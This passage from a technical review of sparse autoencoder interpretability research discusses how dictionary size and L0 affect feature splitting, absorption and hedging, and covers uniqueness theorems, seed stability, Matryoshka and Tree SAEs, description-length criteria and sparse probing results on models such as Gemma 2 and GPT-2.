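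A low similarity doesn't show that the latents are right. Principal component analysis returns perpendicular directions, so it would get a perfect score even if they matched nothing in the model. The measure also ignores the encoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a latent can have the correct decoder direction but almost never fire on its feature, because other latents are active instead.

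The correct latents might also be similar to one another, for example if they represent related features or cover a single continuous concept. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that latents in public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have much closer neighbours than random directions would. Some of this similarity could come from latents that mix features, and some from similarity between the model's own features. If the model's features are similar, the L0 with the lowest average similarity between latents may not give the most accurate latents. The artificial data in *Sparse but Wrong* can't show whether this happens, because every feature in them is a single direction.

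There may be no single right L0 for all the latents in a dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly the activations of Gemma 2 2B pointed along each latent's direction. If latents contain parts of many unrelated features, these values should spread widely around zero. The spread was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and much narrower at 200. At 750, the spread around zero was narrower still, but a large group of high values also appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents had become cleaner while others had begun to mix features, so 750 was too low for some and too high for others.

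This is plausible because a BatchTopK SAE applies one cut-off to all its latents, and in the earlier first-letter experiments the best balance between misses and false alarms differed from letter to letter. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, also did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at sparse probing when L0 was high.

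## Do the features settle once the dictionary is large enough?

Splitting and mixing both depend on limits the analyst sets. Perhaps a large enough dictionary with a suitable L0 would contain the model's real features, and enlarging it further would only add rarer ones. The best support for this view comes from theorems proving that sparse data often have only one correct dictionary, together with recent experiments in which many latents persisted through large increases in dictionary size.

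### When sparse data have only one dictionary

Suppose each data point is a sum of at most $k$ of $m$ fixed directions, each at some strength, and an analyst sees only the sums. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the analyst can recover the directions if two conditions hold. Two different combinations of at most $k$ directions must never give the same sum (the spark condition), and the data must contain enough examples of every possible choice of $k$ directions, at varied strengths. Any dictionary with $m$ entries that rebuilds all the data exactly, using at most $k$ entries per data point, must then match the original except for the order and scale of its entries.

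The idea is easiest to see for $k=2$. All sums of the same two directions lie in a plane, so an alternative dictionary needs two entries in that plane. Two planes that share one direction intersect along a line, which identifies that direction.

The theorem requires an impossible amount of data at the scale of an SAE. With 16,384 dictionary entries and 64 active at once, there are more than $10^{180}$ possible sets of active entries.

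Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, weakened these conditions. Their theorem allows for noise, and the error in the recovered directions grows only in proportion to it. The data also don't have to include every combination of $k$ directions. It is enough that every direction is in the same number of combinations, and that no other direction is in all the combinations that contain it. For example, if 100 directions are arranged in a 10 × 10 grid, the 20 combinations formed by the rows and columns are enough, because each direction is the only one in both its row and its column. The theorem still needs a huge number of examples of each combination.

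Garfinkle and Hillar also considered an analyst who overestimates the size of the dictionary. If the dictionary has $\bar m$ entries instead of $m$, the theorem guarantees that at least

$$m-(r-1)(\bar m-m)$$

of the original directions are among them. In the grid, $r$ is 2, so a dictionary with 110 entries must contain at least 90 of the 100 directions, but the guarantee disappears at 200.

### A theory of atomic features

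Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so a useful theory has to cover dictionaries of the wrong size. Peng and colleagues developed one from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. They postulate that a model represents every text $x$ as

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}z_i(x)\,a_i ,$$

where the $a_i$ are $M$ fixed directions, the strengths $z_i(x)$ are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero for any one text. They also require any $2K$ of the directions to be clearly independent, which is a stronger form of the spark condition. These $M$ features are the atomic features.

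Peng and colleagues' first theorem compares the atomic dictionary with rivals that also represent every text exactly and have similarly independent directions. If the texts include every combination of $K$ features, at sufficiently varied strengths, no rival can represent them all with fewer than $K$ active entries per text. A rival with fewer than $M$ entries in total needs at least $2K$ active entries for some texts. Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing the word "sidewalktree" for a view one sees every day. Someone with this word but no word for "tree" would need a second word to cancel the sidewalk when describing a tree alone. The theorem doesn't rule out rivals that have more than $M$ entries and at least $K$ active, so it doesn't show that an oversized dictionary would still use the atomic features.

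The second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, is about dictionaries that are too small. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all the features that are rarer than the $m$ most common ones. If an SAE has $m$ latents, an L0 of $K$, and an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible, it must contain a close match for every atomic feature with

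$$p_i\ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and more features qualify. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the most common features and add rarer ones in order of frequency. This fits the finding that common chemical elements had their own latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs while rare ones didn't.

The guarantee is weak, though. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of the dictionary size, so doubling that number takes a dictionary four times as large. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

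A third theorem extends the principle to hierarchies, in which a parent feature is active whenever one of its children is. A large enough dictionary then has separate latents that fire on almost the same texts as the parent and each child. This result differs from the earlier absorption example because the parent and child in that example always had the same strength. The child latent could therefore include part of the parent's direction, which let the parent latent stay inactive. Peng and colleagues instead assume that the child is sometimes much stronger than the parent. On those texts, such a child latent would add too much of the parent's direction, and the parent latent can't be negative to correct this.

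### One, two or three latents for pets

Peng and colleagues use a small example to explain why splitting might be temporary. Suppose a model represents texts about cats as "pet" plus "cat" and texts about dogs as "pet" plus "dog", where the three directions are perpendicular and have length one. The best dictionary depends on how many latents are available:

| Latents | Their directions | Active on a text about cats | Squared error |
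|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "pet" with some "cat" and "dog" | the only latent | 0.5 |
| 2 | "pet + cat" and "pet + dog" | "pet + cat" | 0 |
| 3 | "pet", "cat" and "dog" | "pet" and "cat" | 0 |

When the dictionary has only one latent, that latent fires on all pets. With two latents, neither does, so the broad category seems to have split. With three, there is again a latent that fires on all pets.

Two latents already rebuild everything in the table with only one active at a time, so the table alone doesn't show why training would bring "pet" back. The reason depends on the features varying in strength. If "pet" and "cat" vary independently between 0 and 1, the "pet + cat" latent on its own leaves an average squared error of about 0.08, because it can add them only in equal amounts. Three latents can remove this error if two can be active at once and one is used for both animals. That shared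 latent has to be "pet", the only direction that texts about cats have in common with texts about dogs.

With a fourth latent, the dictionary could instead use one pair of latents for cats and another for dogs, again with no error but with no latent for pets in general. The theorems exclude this dictionary because four directions in a three-dimensional space can't be linearly independent, but ordinary SAE training doesn't rule it out. In practice, a spare latent would often reduce the error more by representing a feature the dictionary lacks, which is probably the better reason to expect the "pet" latent to remain.

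Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern for words starting with "a" in SAEs trained on one of Google's models. For each beginning, the table shows the share of words on which the SAE's latent for "a" fired.

| Latents | L0 | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

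With 2,048 latents, narrower latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of those words, and each contained some of the "a" direction. With 131,072 latents, the SAE had both a general "a" latent and separate latents for the four longer beginnings.

However, L0 was four times as high in the largest SAE. When Peng and colleagues raised the L0 of the smaller SAEs to 128 as well, the dip in the middle disappeared. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from setting L0 too low, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that many SAEs are too sparse. The return of the "a" latent is therefore weak evidence that a larger dictionary alone would be enough.

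### Tests on two embedding models

The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE will have matches in every larger one, that SAEs trained on different texts will share latents, and that large SAEs will contain both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million vectors from each model, with dictionary sizes doubling from 512 to 131,072 latents, and raised L0 from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew.

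The next table shows the share of latents whose decoder directions had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. Because L0 had changed along with size, Peng and colleagues also retrained three of the smaller SAEs with an L0 of 128.

| Latents in the smaller SAE | Gemini, original L0 | Gemini, L0 of 128 | Nemotron, original L0 | Nemotron, L0 of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
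| 512 | 59% | 43% | 51% | 41% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 59% | 69% | 64% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 39% | 42% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a larger dictionary simply cuts every unit into smaller ones. Most latents in the 4,096-latent SAE had matches in all five dictionaries it was compared with, the largest of which was 32 times its size. When Peng and colleagues ran k-means on the same vectors, all the clusters became smaller as the number of clusters increased. The larger SAEs instead kept about as many common latents as the smaller ones and added a long tail of rare ones, although their higher L0 also left more room for common latents. Frequent latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts, but this relationship was weaker in the smallest SAEs.

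Latents that point in similar directions can still fire on different words. The "a" latent in the 2,048-latent SAE points almost the same way as the one in the largest SAE, so it would count as a match, but it missed about three-quarters of the words starting with "ab". Peng and colleagues therefore also compared when latents fire, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7. By this measure, 60% of the 4,096 latents persisted for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron, so the result doesn't depend on direction alone.

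For the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched from one collection to another. Principal component analysis, the baseline, never exceeded 15%, and half of its comparisons were at 1% or below. Principal components are known to change easily with the data, so this baseline is fairly easy to beat. Some of the collections also overlapped, which probably increased the number of matches between SAEs. But two of the pairs had no data sets in common, and their SAEs still shared at least a quarter of their directions.

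The third test used known hierarchies: the first one or two letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of about 69,000 cities, and six taxonomic ranks covering about 123,000 species. For each category, Peng and colleagues picked the latent that detected it best on one half of the data and scored it on the other half. The average score was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents for every level of all three hierarchies. Some of the improvement may come from having more latents to choose from, and these SAEs also had the highest L0. The wording of the texts also mattered, as no SAE reliably detected a city's continent until the researchers embedded a question asking which continent the city was in.

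Peng and colleagues also searched the largest Gemini SAE for hierarchies without using labels. They found 114,762 pairs of latents in which one (the parent) usually fires whenever the other (the child) does but also fires on many other texts. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane. This shows that broad and narrow latents can exist side by side in an ordinary SAE. The result is consistent with Dorrell's proof that such pairs are unstable, because that proof concerns SAEs with an L1 penalty and parents that fire every time the child does, while Peng and colleagues counted a pair if the parent fired on a little over 70% of the child's texts.

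### Different seeds, different latents

If training reliably found the atomic features, two SAEs that differ only in their random seed should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, two such SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Two with 32,768 latents, trained on the small open model Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. By contrast, an early study, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that its training runs were robust to the seed.

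Many of the latents that didn't reappear were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A latent with a clear label may therefore be missing from the next run.

The type of SAE explains part of the disagreement between these studies, because SAEs with an L1 penalty vary less between seeds than TopK SAEs do. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this on GPT-2. In their main TopK setting, 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. With an L1 penalty and a similar L0, 81% were stable and only 0.3% unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations instead of 89%. Longer training made TopK SAEs more stable up to a point, but about 8% of their latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

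Peng and colleagues retrained three of their Gemini SAEs with new seeds. The share of latents with a match fell from 92% at 512 latents to 87% at 4,096 and 54% at 32,768, but the number of matched latents rose from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856. This largely reconciles the two sides, since larger SAEs can have more features in common even as a growing share of each dictionary appears in only one run.

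At 32,768 latents, 48% of the Gemini latents had matches in both larger SAEs, not much below the 54% that had a match in a single SAE of the same size. Much of the apparent effect of size at that scale may therefore be due to the seed.

### What are the unstable latents?

The recovery principle does not guarantee that rare features will be recovered, so some instability is compatible with it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. They also matter less, since removing a random set of stable latents harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents mostly responded to things like punctuation and word fragments, while more of the stable ones related to phrases, grammar or meaning.

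Even so, the unstable latents as a group occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run, although their individual directions changed, so they weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 100 features, of which 80 had unrelated directions and 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. A fixed set of features can therefore exist even if training can't find them one by one. But the same instability would appear if the plane held a continuous concept with no separate features, so we can't use it to determine which is true of GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues present features sharing a plane as one possible cause of instability.

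The share of stable latents collapsed in SAEs trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, even though automatic explanations of the latents could still score well. The text and the SAE training were the same for both models, so this collapse is good evidence that the stable latents of the real GPT-2 reflect something it learned.

However, analysts can't use stability to choose L0, because an SAE with too low an L0 may make the same mistakes in every run. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised L0 from 32 to 80, the share of stable latents fell from 62% to 50%. An analyst who wanted agreement between seeds would therefore choose a low L0, but low L0 mixed features in artificial data and broke up the "a" latent in the Gemini SAEs.

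### Why the evidence points in different directions

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers count matches. Peng and colleagues counted two features as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* used a stricter test, in which the encoder directions also had to reach 0.7 and a feature had to have the same partner in both comparisons.

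The studies also decomposed different things. An embedding summarises a whole text, while the activations in the seed studies describe single tokens in context. Features for word fragments and punctuation, which were common among the unstable latents in GPT-2, may be less useful for describing embeddings. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream, the running sum of activations that a language model's layers read and add to, as a natural next test. Until someone runs that test, their 70% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for language models in general.

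The biggest theoretical conflict is with Dorrell's result that a wide enough dictionary ends up with a separate latent for every ray of data. The two results assume different training objectives. Dorrell's penalises total activity, so replacing two active latents with one combined latent always lowers the penalty. Peng and colleagues fix the number of active latents at $K$ and reward only accuracy, so a combined latent can't improve on $K$ latents that already rebuild a text perfectly. TopK SAEs are closer to Peng's objective, but only when L0 is high enough to cover the features in a text. Otherwise, a combined latent frees a slot for another feature, and splitting helps again.

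The experiments don't come close to testing the wide limit. The largest SAE had one latent for roughly every 685 vectors in its training data, so it couldn't have given each vector its own latent.

The theorems also depend on how varied the data are. The first requires every combination of $K$ features to occur, so it doesn't apply if nothing can be both red and blue. The recovery principle allows such exclusions, as long as no feature always accompanies another. But it requires feature strengths to vary, which they didn't in the example of coloured shapes. Some features of text, such as whether a word starts with "s", may also be close to all-or-nothing. For such features, the theory gives less reason to expect the broad latent to come back.

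### Features shared by two models

Peng and colleagues suggest that atomic features might not be specific to any one model. If different models learn the same features but store them along different directions, latents from two models should fire on the same texts. With 131,072 latents in each SAE, about 11,000 Gemini latents had a one-to-one match in Nemotron with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had one when the threshold was lowered to 0.5. The matches included latents for trade tariffs, mechanical bearings, comments in computer code, and species of milkvetch.

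So many matches are very unlikely to occur by chance, and the directions themselves can't explain them, because the two models have different activation spaces. But the shared latents may partly reflect the texts, because both SAEs were trained on nearly the same collection, and any model that is good at representing meaning has to distinguish texts about tariffs from texts about plants. The matches are better evidence that these categories are useful for describing human writing than that either model represents them as indivisible.

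The matched latents make up only 8% of each dictionary at the stricter threshold. The two models could still have much in common, since nearly half the latents in a 32,768-latent Gemini SAE had no match even in a second SAE trained on the same model.

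## Can the choice of granularity be taken out of the analyst's hands?

An ordinary SAE tends to absorb broad concepts if it is wide and mix features if it is narrow, and nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. Several groups have therefore tried to let training or a formal criterion determine the granularity. All of their methods still require the analyst to set something. Some return several granularities at once, so there is less need to choose one, and others replace dictionary size or L0 with a different number.

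### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, return several granularities. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and required the first few thousand to rebuild each activation without help from the rest. Apart from a small term that keeps latents from going permanently silent, the loss is

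$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x-\hat{x}_{m_i}\|^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}_{m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. Their main SAEs had 65,536 latents and five nested sizes: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

This penalizes absorption between latents in different groups. In the earlier example, suppose the "starts with S" and "short" directions are perpendicular and have length one, with the S latent in the first group and the "short" latent in the last. If both latents fire on the word "short", the first group misses only the "short" direction, for a squared error of 1. If the S latent doesn't fire and the "short" latent supplies both directions, the full dictionary still reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the first group's error rises to 2. The error rises by 1 at each of the four levels that lack the "short" latent, so absorption adds 4 to the loss. But if both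 latents are in the same group, every level includes both or neither, so absorption adds nothing to the loss.

On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 5%, compared with 49% for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. But it explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%). The Matryoshka SAE's latents were harder to build from one another. In a related comparison, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the decoder directions of the largest Matryoshka SAE, compared with 55% for BatchTopK.

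These results show that one dictionary can contain both broad and narrow latents. They are weaker evidence that the model has the broad categories, because an SAE that must reconstruct every activation with 2,048 latents will learn broad latents even if the model lacks those categories.

The analyst still chooses the nested sizes. When Bussmann and colleagues used three levels instead of five, absorption increased but the reconstructions did less damage to the language model's predictions. Ten levels reduced absorption slightly, but harmed the predictions more and made the latents harder to explain. Drawing the sizes at random during training gave similar or slightly worse scores, and the analyst still has to choose the distribution they are drawn from. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the exact number of levels isn't critical.

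### Why nesting brings back hedging

The first level of a Matryoshka SAE is a narrow SAE, so it is prone to feature hedging. Chanin and colleagues found that nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging, and suggested multiplying each level's error by a weight. Setting the inner levels' weights to zero gives an ordinary SAE, which is subject to absorption, while making them very large causes the inner latents to hedge.

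In artificial data with one parent feature and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level made the parent's latent almost exactly right. At this weight two errors roughly cancelled, because hedging adds some of each child to the parent latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some.

On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues used five levels and set each level's weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the smallest level a weight of about 0.32, beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, but higher multiples did better on one. The paper also shows that a single weight can't always balance the two errors for every feature. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but training would then need a criterion for setting thousands of weights.

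### Latents arranged in trees

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which narrow latent belongs to which broad one. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) adds these links by giving every top-level latent its own small SAE, which runs only when that latent is active. In one example, the top-level latent fires on text about marriage, and its small SAE includes latents for divorce and engagement.

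This design reconstructed Gemma 2 2B's activations better than an ordinary SAE. But the analyst sets the number of parents, and every parent gets the same number of children (16 or 64 in the experiments), however varied its subject is. Only one child per parent can be active at a time, so a "dog" latent couldn't have both "labrador" and "puppy" active beneath it.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, let training decide which parent each child belongs to. They first had to say what makes a link genuine. The usual rule is activation coverage, the share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires:

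$$\text{coverage}(p,c)=\frac{\#\{x: f_p(x)>0 \text{ and } f_c(x)>0\}}{\#\{x: f_c(x)>0\}} .$$

Cao and colleagues show that high coverage can link unrelated latents. One latent with no clear meaning fired on about 20% of all tokens, so it appeared to be the parent of many others. Another fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It appeared to be the parent of a latent for political parties because it also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat". Peng and colleagues found their parent–child pairs in a similar way, so some of those pairs may also be unrelated.

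Cao and colleagues therefore added a second condition. They train a linear probe to detect the inputs on which the child fires, and call the probe's direction $d_c^*$. The score for a link is

$$S(p,c)=\min\left(d_c^*\cdot d_c,\; d_c^*\cdot d_p\right),$$

which is high only if the parent's direction $d_p$ and the child's direction $d_c$ both point towards the child's concept. In their experiments, a link passed if it had enough coverage and both directions were among the five in the dictionary most similar to $d_c^*$. The latent for political parties had a much lower score than the time latent's real children.

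In a Tree SAE, a child can fire only when its parent does, and a loss similar to the Matryoshka loss trains each layer of the tree to reconstruct the activation together with the layers above it. Training periodically moves children that have stopped firing to the parents whose inputs have the largest accumulated error. The number of children per parent therefore depends on the data, but the analyst still sets the number of layers, their sizes and L0.

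On GPT-2, far more links passed the test in Tree SAEs than in Matryoshka or TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and better reconstruction. However, the gate guarantees full coverage, and Cao and colleagues prove that the loss pushes the parent's direction towards the child's concept. The high pass rate therefore shows that training worked as designed, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-2 organises these concepts in a tree. Some links still failed the test, and Tree SAEs had more dead latents than the other types.

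### The shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a criterion that doesn't refer to breadth at all. Imagine sending a model's activations to someone else by first sending the dictionary and then, for each activation, a code listing the active latents and their strengths. The best SAE is the one with the shortest total message. For $n$ activations of $d$ dimensions and a dictionary of $D$ latents, the cost in bits is roughly

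$$\underbrace{n\,L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)}_{\text{codes}}+\underbrace{D\,d\,b}_{\text{dictionary}} .$$

Identifying an active latent takes $\log_2 D$ bits, recording its strength takes $B$ bits, and storing each number in the dictionary takes $b$ bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the first term to a public SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, of which an average of 65 are active on each token (the L0). Each active latent takes 7 bits for its strength and 14.6 bits to identify it, so the code takes $65\times(7+14.6)\approx 1{,}405$ bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. At 8 bits per number, the dictionary adds about 154 million bits, which is more than the codes for 100,000 tokens but negligible compared with the codes for a billion.

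At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible activation, with only one latent active at a time. By the formula, each code would then take about 2,006 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, apparently because they multiplied two terms that the formula adds.) The dictionary would need more than $10^{600}$ entries. Description length therefore rules out this useless SAE, which memorises every activation, but reconstruction error and L0 alone do not.

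Description length can also discourage splitting. If a latent is either on or off and fires with probability $p$, the shortest code for it averages $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits. Suppose two features are each present on 20% of inputs. An SAE could have one latent for each feature, or three latents: one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone, and one for both together.

| How often both features occur together | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
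|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of inputs (independent) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 1.51 |
| 15% of inputs (correlated) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 1.18 |

L0 is lower with three latents in both cases, but description length favours them only when the features often occur together.

The criterion can also favour keeping a broad latent. If 20% of inputs mention an animal and 5% mention a bird, separate latents for "bird" and "any other animal" take 0.896 bits. An "animal" latent, followed by a "bird" latent whose state is sent only when "animal" is active, takes 0.884. The difference is small, but L0 would favour the separate latents.

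Minimising description length doesn't always avoid combinations, though. Take the three colours and three shapes from earlier, all equally common. With a separate code for each latent, the six broad latents take 5.5 bits per input and the nine combinations take 4.5, so with enough data the combinations give the shorter total description. A code that uses the fact that every input has exactly one colour and one shape takes 3.2 bits with either dictionary, and the six latents then give the shorter total because their dictionary is smaller. The units therefore still depend on the analyst's choice of code.

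Ayonrinde and colleagues also tested the criterion on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs that had nearly the same reconstruction error. Wide, sparse SAEs learned units that resembled whole digits, and narrow, dense ones learned small fragments. The shortest description came from an SAE of intermediate width and sparsity, whose units resembled pen strokes.

The main objection is that message lengths can be fairly compared only between SAEs that reconstruct about equally well. An SAE whose latents never fire needs no message, so the analyst must first set a maximum error and compare only the SAEs that stay below it. A looser limit allows shorter messages and will often favour fewer or broader units. The analyst also has to decide whether to measure error in the activations or in the language model's predictions, and the two measures can give different results. At higher L0s, for example,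 Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs explained less variance than BatchTopK SAEs but degraded predictions about as much.

### Penalising latents that break down into others

Levinson's method, which trains an SAE together with a meta-SAE, works on the latents themselves. If $\hat d_j$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of latent $j$'s direction $d_j$, the SAE pays a penalty proportional to the average over all latents of

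$$p_j=\exp\left(-\frac{\|d_j-\hat d_j\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The penalty on a latent is 1 when the meta-SAE rebuilds it perfectly and shrinks as the error grows. Training alternates between the two networks, so the SAE moves its latents away from what the meta-SAE can rebuild, and the meta-SAE then adapts to the changed latents. This separated the two senses of "too" and split a latent for "let" into three, one each for suggestions ("let's go"), changes of topic ("let me now turn to") and permission.

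Levinson tried nine combinations of penalty strength and $\sigma^2$ and selected one mainly because its latents fired together least. The choice matters because, as noted earlier, the strongest penalty backfired. The size of the meta-SAE matters too, since a larger one could rebuild more latents, and more of them would then count as divisible. Levinson accepts that a divisible latent, such as one for Einstein, may still be a good use of a dictionary entry.

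### Letting each input set its own sparsity

Other methods keep an ordinary dictionary but vary the number of active latents for each input. BatchTopK already allows this, but only because some inputs happen to activate more latents strongly. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) added a small network that predicts how many latents each input needs. For images, it predicted few latents for single objects on plain backgrounds and many for crowded scenes or pictures containing text. The analyst sets the target average and a maximum, which was twice the target in the experiments.

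They compared absorption in four types of SAE, each with 16,384 latents, on Gemma 2 2B:

| Target L0 | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.5% | 31.7% | 10.5% | 29.9% |
| 40 | 27.5% | 26.7% | 5.6% | 22.6% |
| 80 | 15.9% | 11.6% | 1.5% | 9.3% |
| 160 | 6.0% | 6.4% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| 320 | 4.8% | 7.2% | 11.0% | 2.9% |

SoftSAE had less absorption than TopK at every target L0 except 20, but the choice of target affected absorption much more than the choice between the two methods. The average L0 therefore still matters even when the method learns the sparsity of each input. The Matryoshka SAE did best at targets up to 160 and worst at 320, so its advantage also depends on L0.

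In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) set the number of active latents by the complexity of the text. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate this complexity from 0 to 10, trained a linear probe to predict the rating from a language model's activations, and converted the prediction into a number of latents between 20 and 320. Their SAEs reconstructed activations better than seven other types at the same average sparsity. The analyst still sets the range and the dictionary size. The ratings also add the assumption that texts GPT-4.1-mini rates as more complex activate more features in the model under study, which need not be true.

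*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) instead trains a single SAE to work at every number of active latents up to a maximum, so the analyst can compare several levels of sparsity without retraining. Dictionary size can also be learned. *SOSAE* (Modi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) penalises units according to their activity and their position in the list, which leaves an inactive part that the analyst can cut off. The strength of this penalty affects how many units remain.

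### Are the new settings easier to choose?

Moving the choice to another setting could still be progress if the units depended less on the new setting than on the old one. Some evidence suggests this is true of Matryoshka SAEs. When Bussmann and colleagues increased the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka SAEs' scores improved or held steady on almost all tests, while the scores of other SAE types often fell. An analyst can therefore choose a large dictionary with less risk of losing the broad latents.

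But similar scores don't show that the latents are the same. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training doesn't guarantee that the same useful features recur across training runs or levels of sparsity. High scores are also limited evidence that the latents are correct, since Shi and colleagues describe SAEs that scored well with nearly random directions.

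A more direct test would be to train Matryoshka SAEs with different nested sizes and match their latents, as Leask and colleagues did for ordinary SAEs. If a first level of 1,000 latents and a first level of 4,000 shared many broad latents that fire on the same text, those latents would be less likely to depend on the sizes the analyst chose.

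## Do practical tests and interventions single out one granularity?

If one dictionary size and one L0 gave the best results whenever researchers put an SAE to work, that would be a reason to think its latents were close to the model's own units. Researchers mainly use three kinds of test:

- Sparse probing: predict a labelled property of a text, such as its language, from a few latents.
- Steering: add a latent's direction to the activations and see how the output changes.
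- Ablation: remove a latent's contribution and measure how much worse the model does. Researchers also use this to trace circuits, which are groups of latents that carry out a task together.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran versions of all three on more than 200 SAEs, each with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. They concluded that no single L0 is best for every task.

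### Sparse probing

To probe for a property, a researcher collects a set of texts $T_1$ that have it and a set $T_0$ that don't, and scores each latent $j$ by the difference in its average activity:

$$s_j=\left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{x\in T_1}f_j(x)-\frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{x\in T_0}f_j(x)\right| .$$

The researcher then trains a simple classifier on the $k$ latents with the highest scores.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, did this for 113 data sets, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with up to a million latents. Dictionary size made almost no difference, but a higher L0 and a larger $k$ helped. The SAE probes still usually did worse than logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) trained directly on the model's activations.

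The size of the dictionary may matter so little because a larger $k$ can make up for splitting. Suppose a dictionary divides a property evenly among $m$ latents that fire on nothing else and never fire together. Each one detects $1/m$ of the positive texts, so its accuracy on a balanced test is $(1+1/m)/2$, which is 75% for two latents and 56% for eight. A probe that uses all $m$ latents is always right. By choosing $k$, the researcher therefore partly decides how many latents may count as one concept. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, one latent was enough to detect the phrase "living room", but they concluded that identifying politicians among historical figures took eight.

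The best L0 for probing also varies between studies. Karvonen and colleagues generally got the best results at moderate values, although SAEs with an L1 penalty did best at an L0 above 200 when the probe could use only one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's probing results peaked near 200.

SAEs with quite different dictionaries can also score well on probing. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data, using five SAE types and seven values of L0. With 16 latents per probe, almost all the SAEs detected individual features with over 99% accuracy, yet the average cosine similarity between their latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Similarly, the bird classifiers' accuracy barely changed with the number of parts. Probes with only four latents were more informative, since their accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the SAEs' average cosine similarity.

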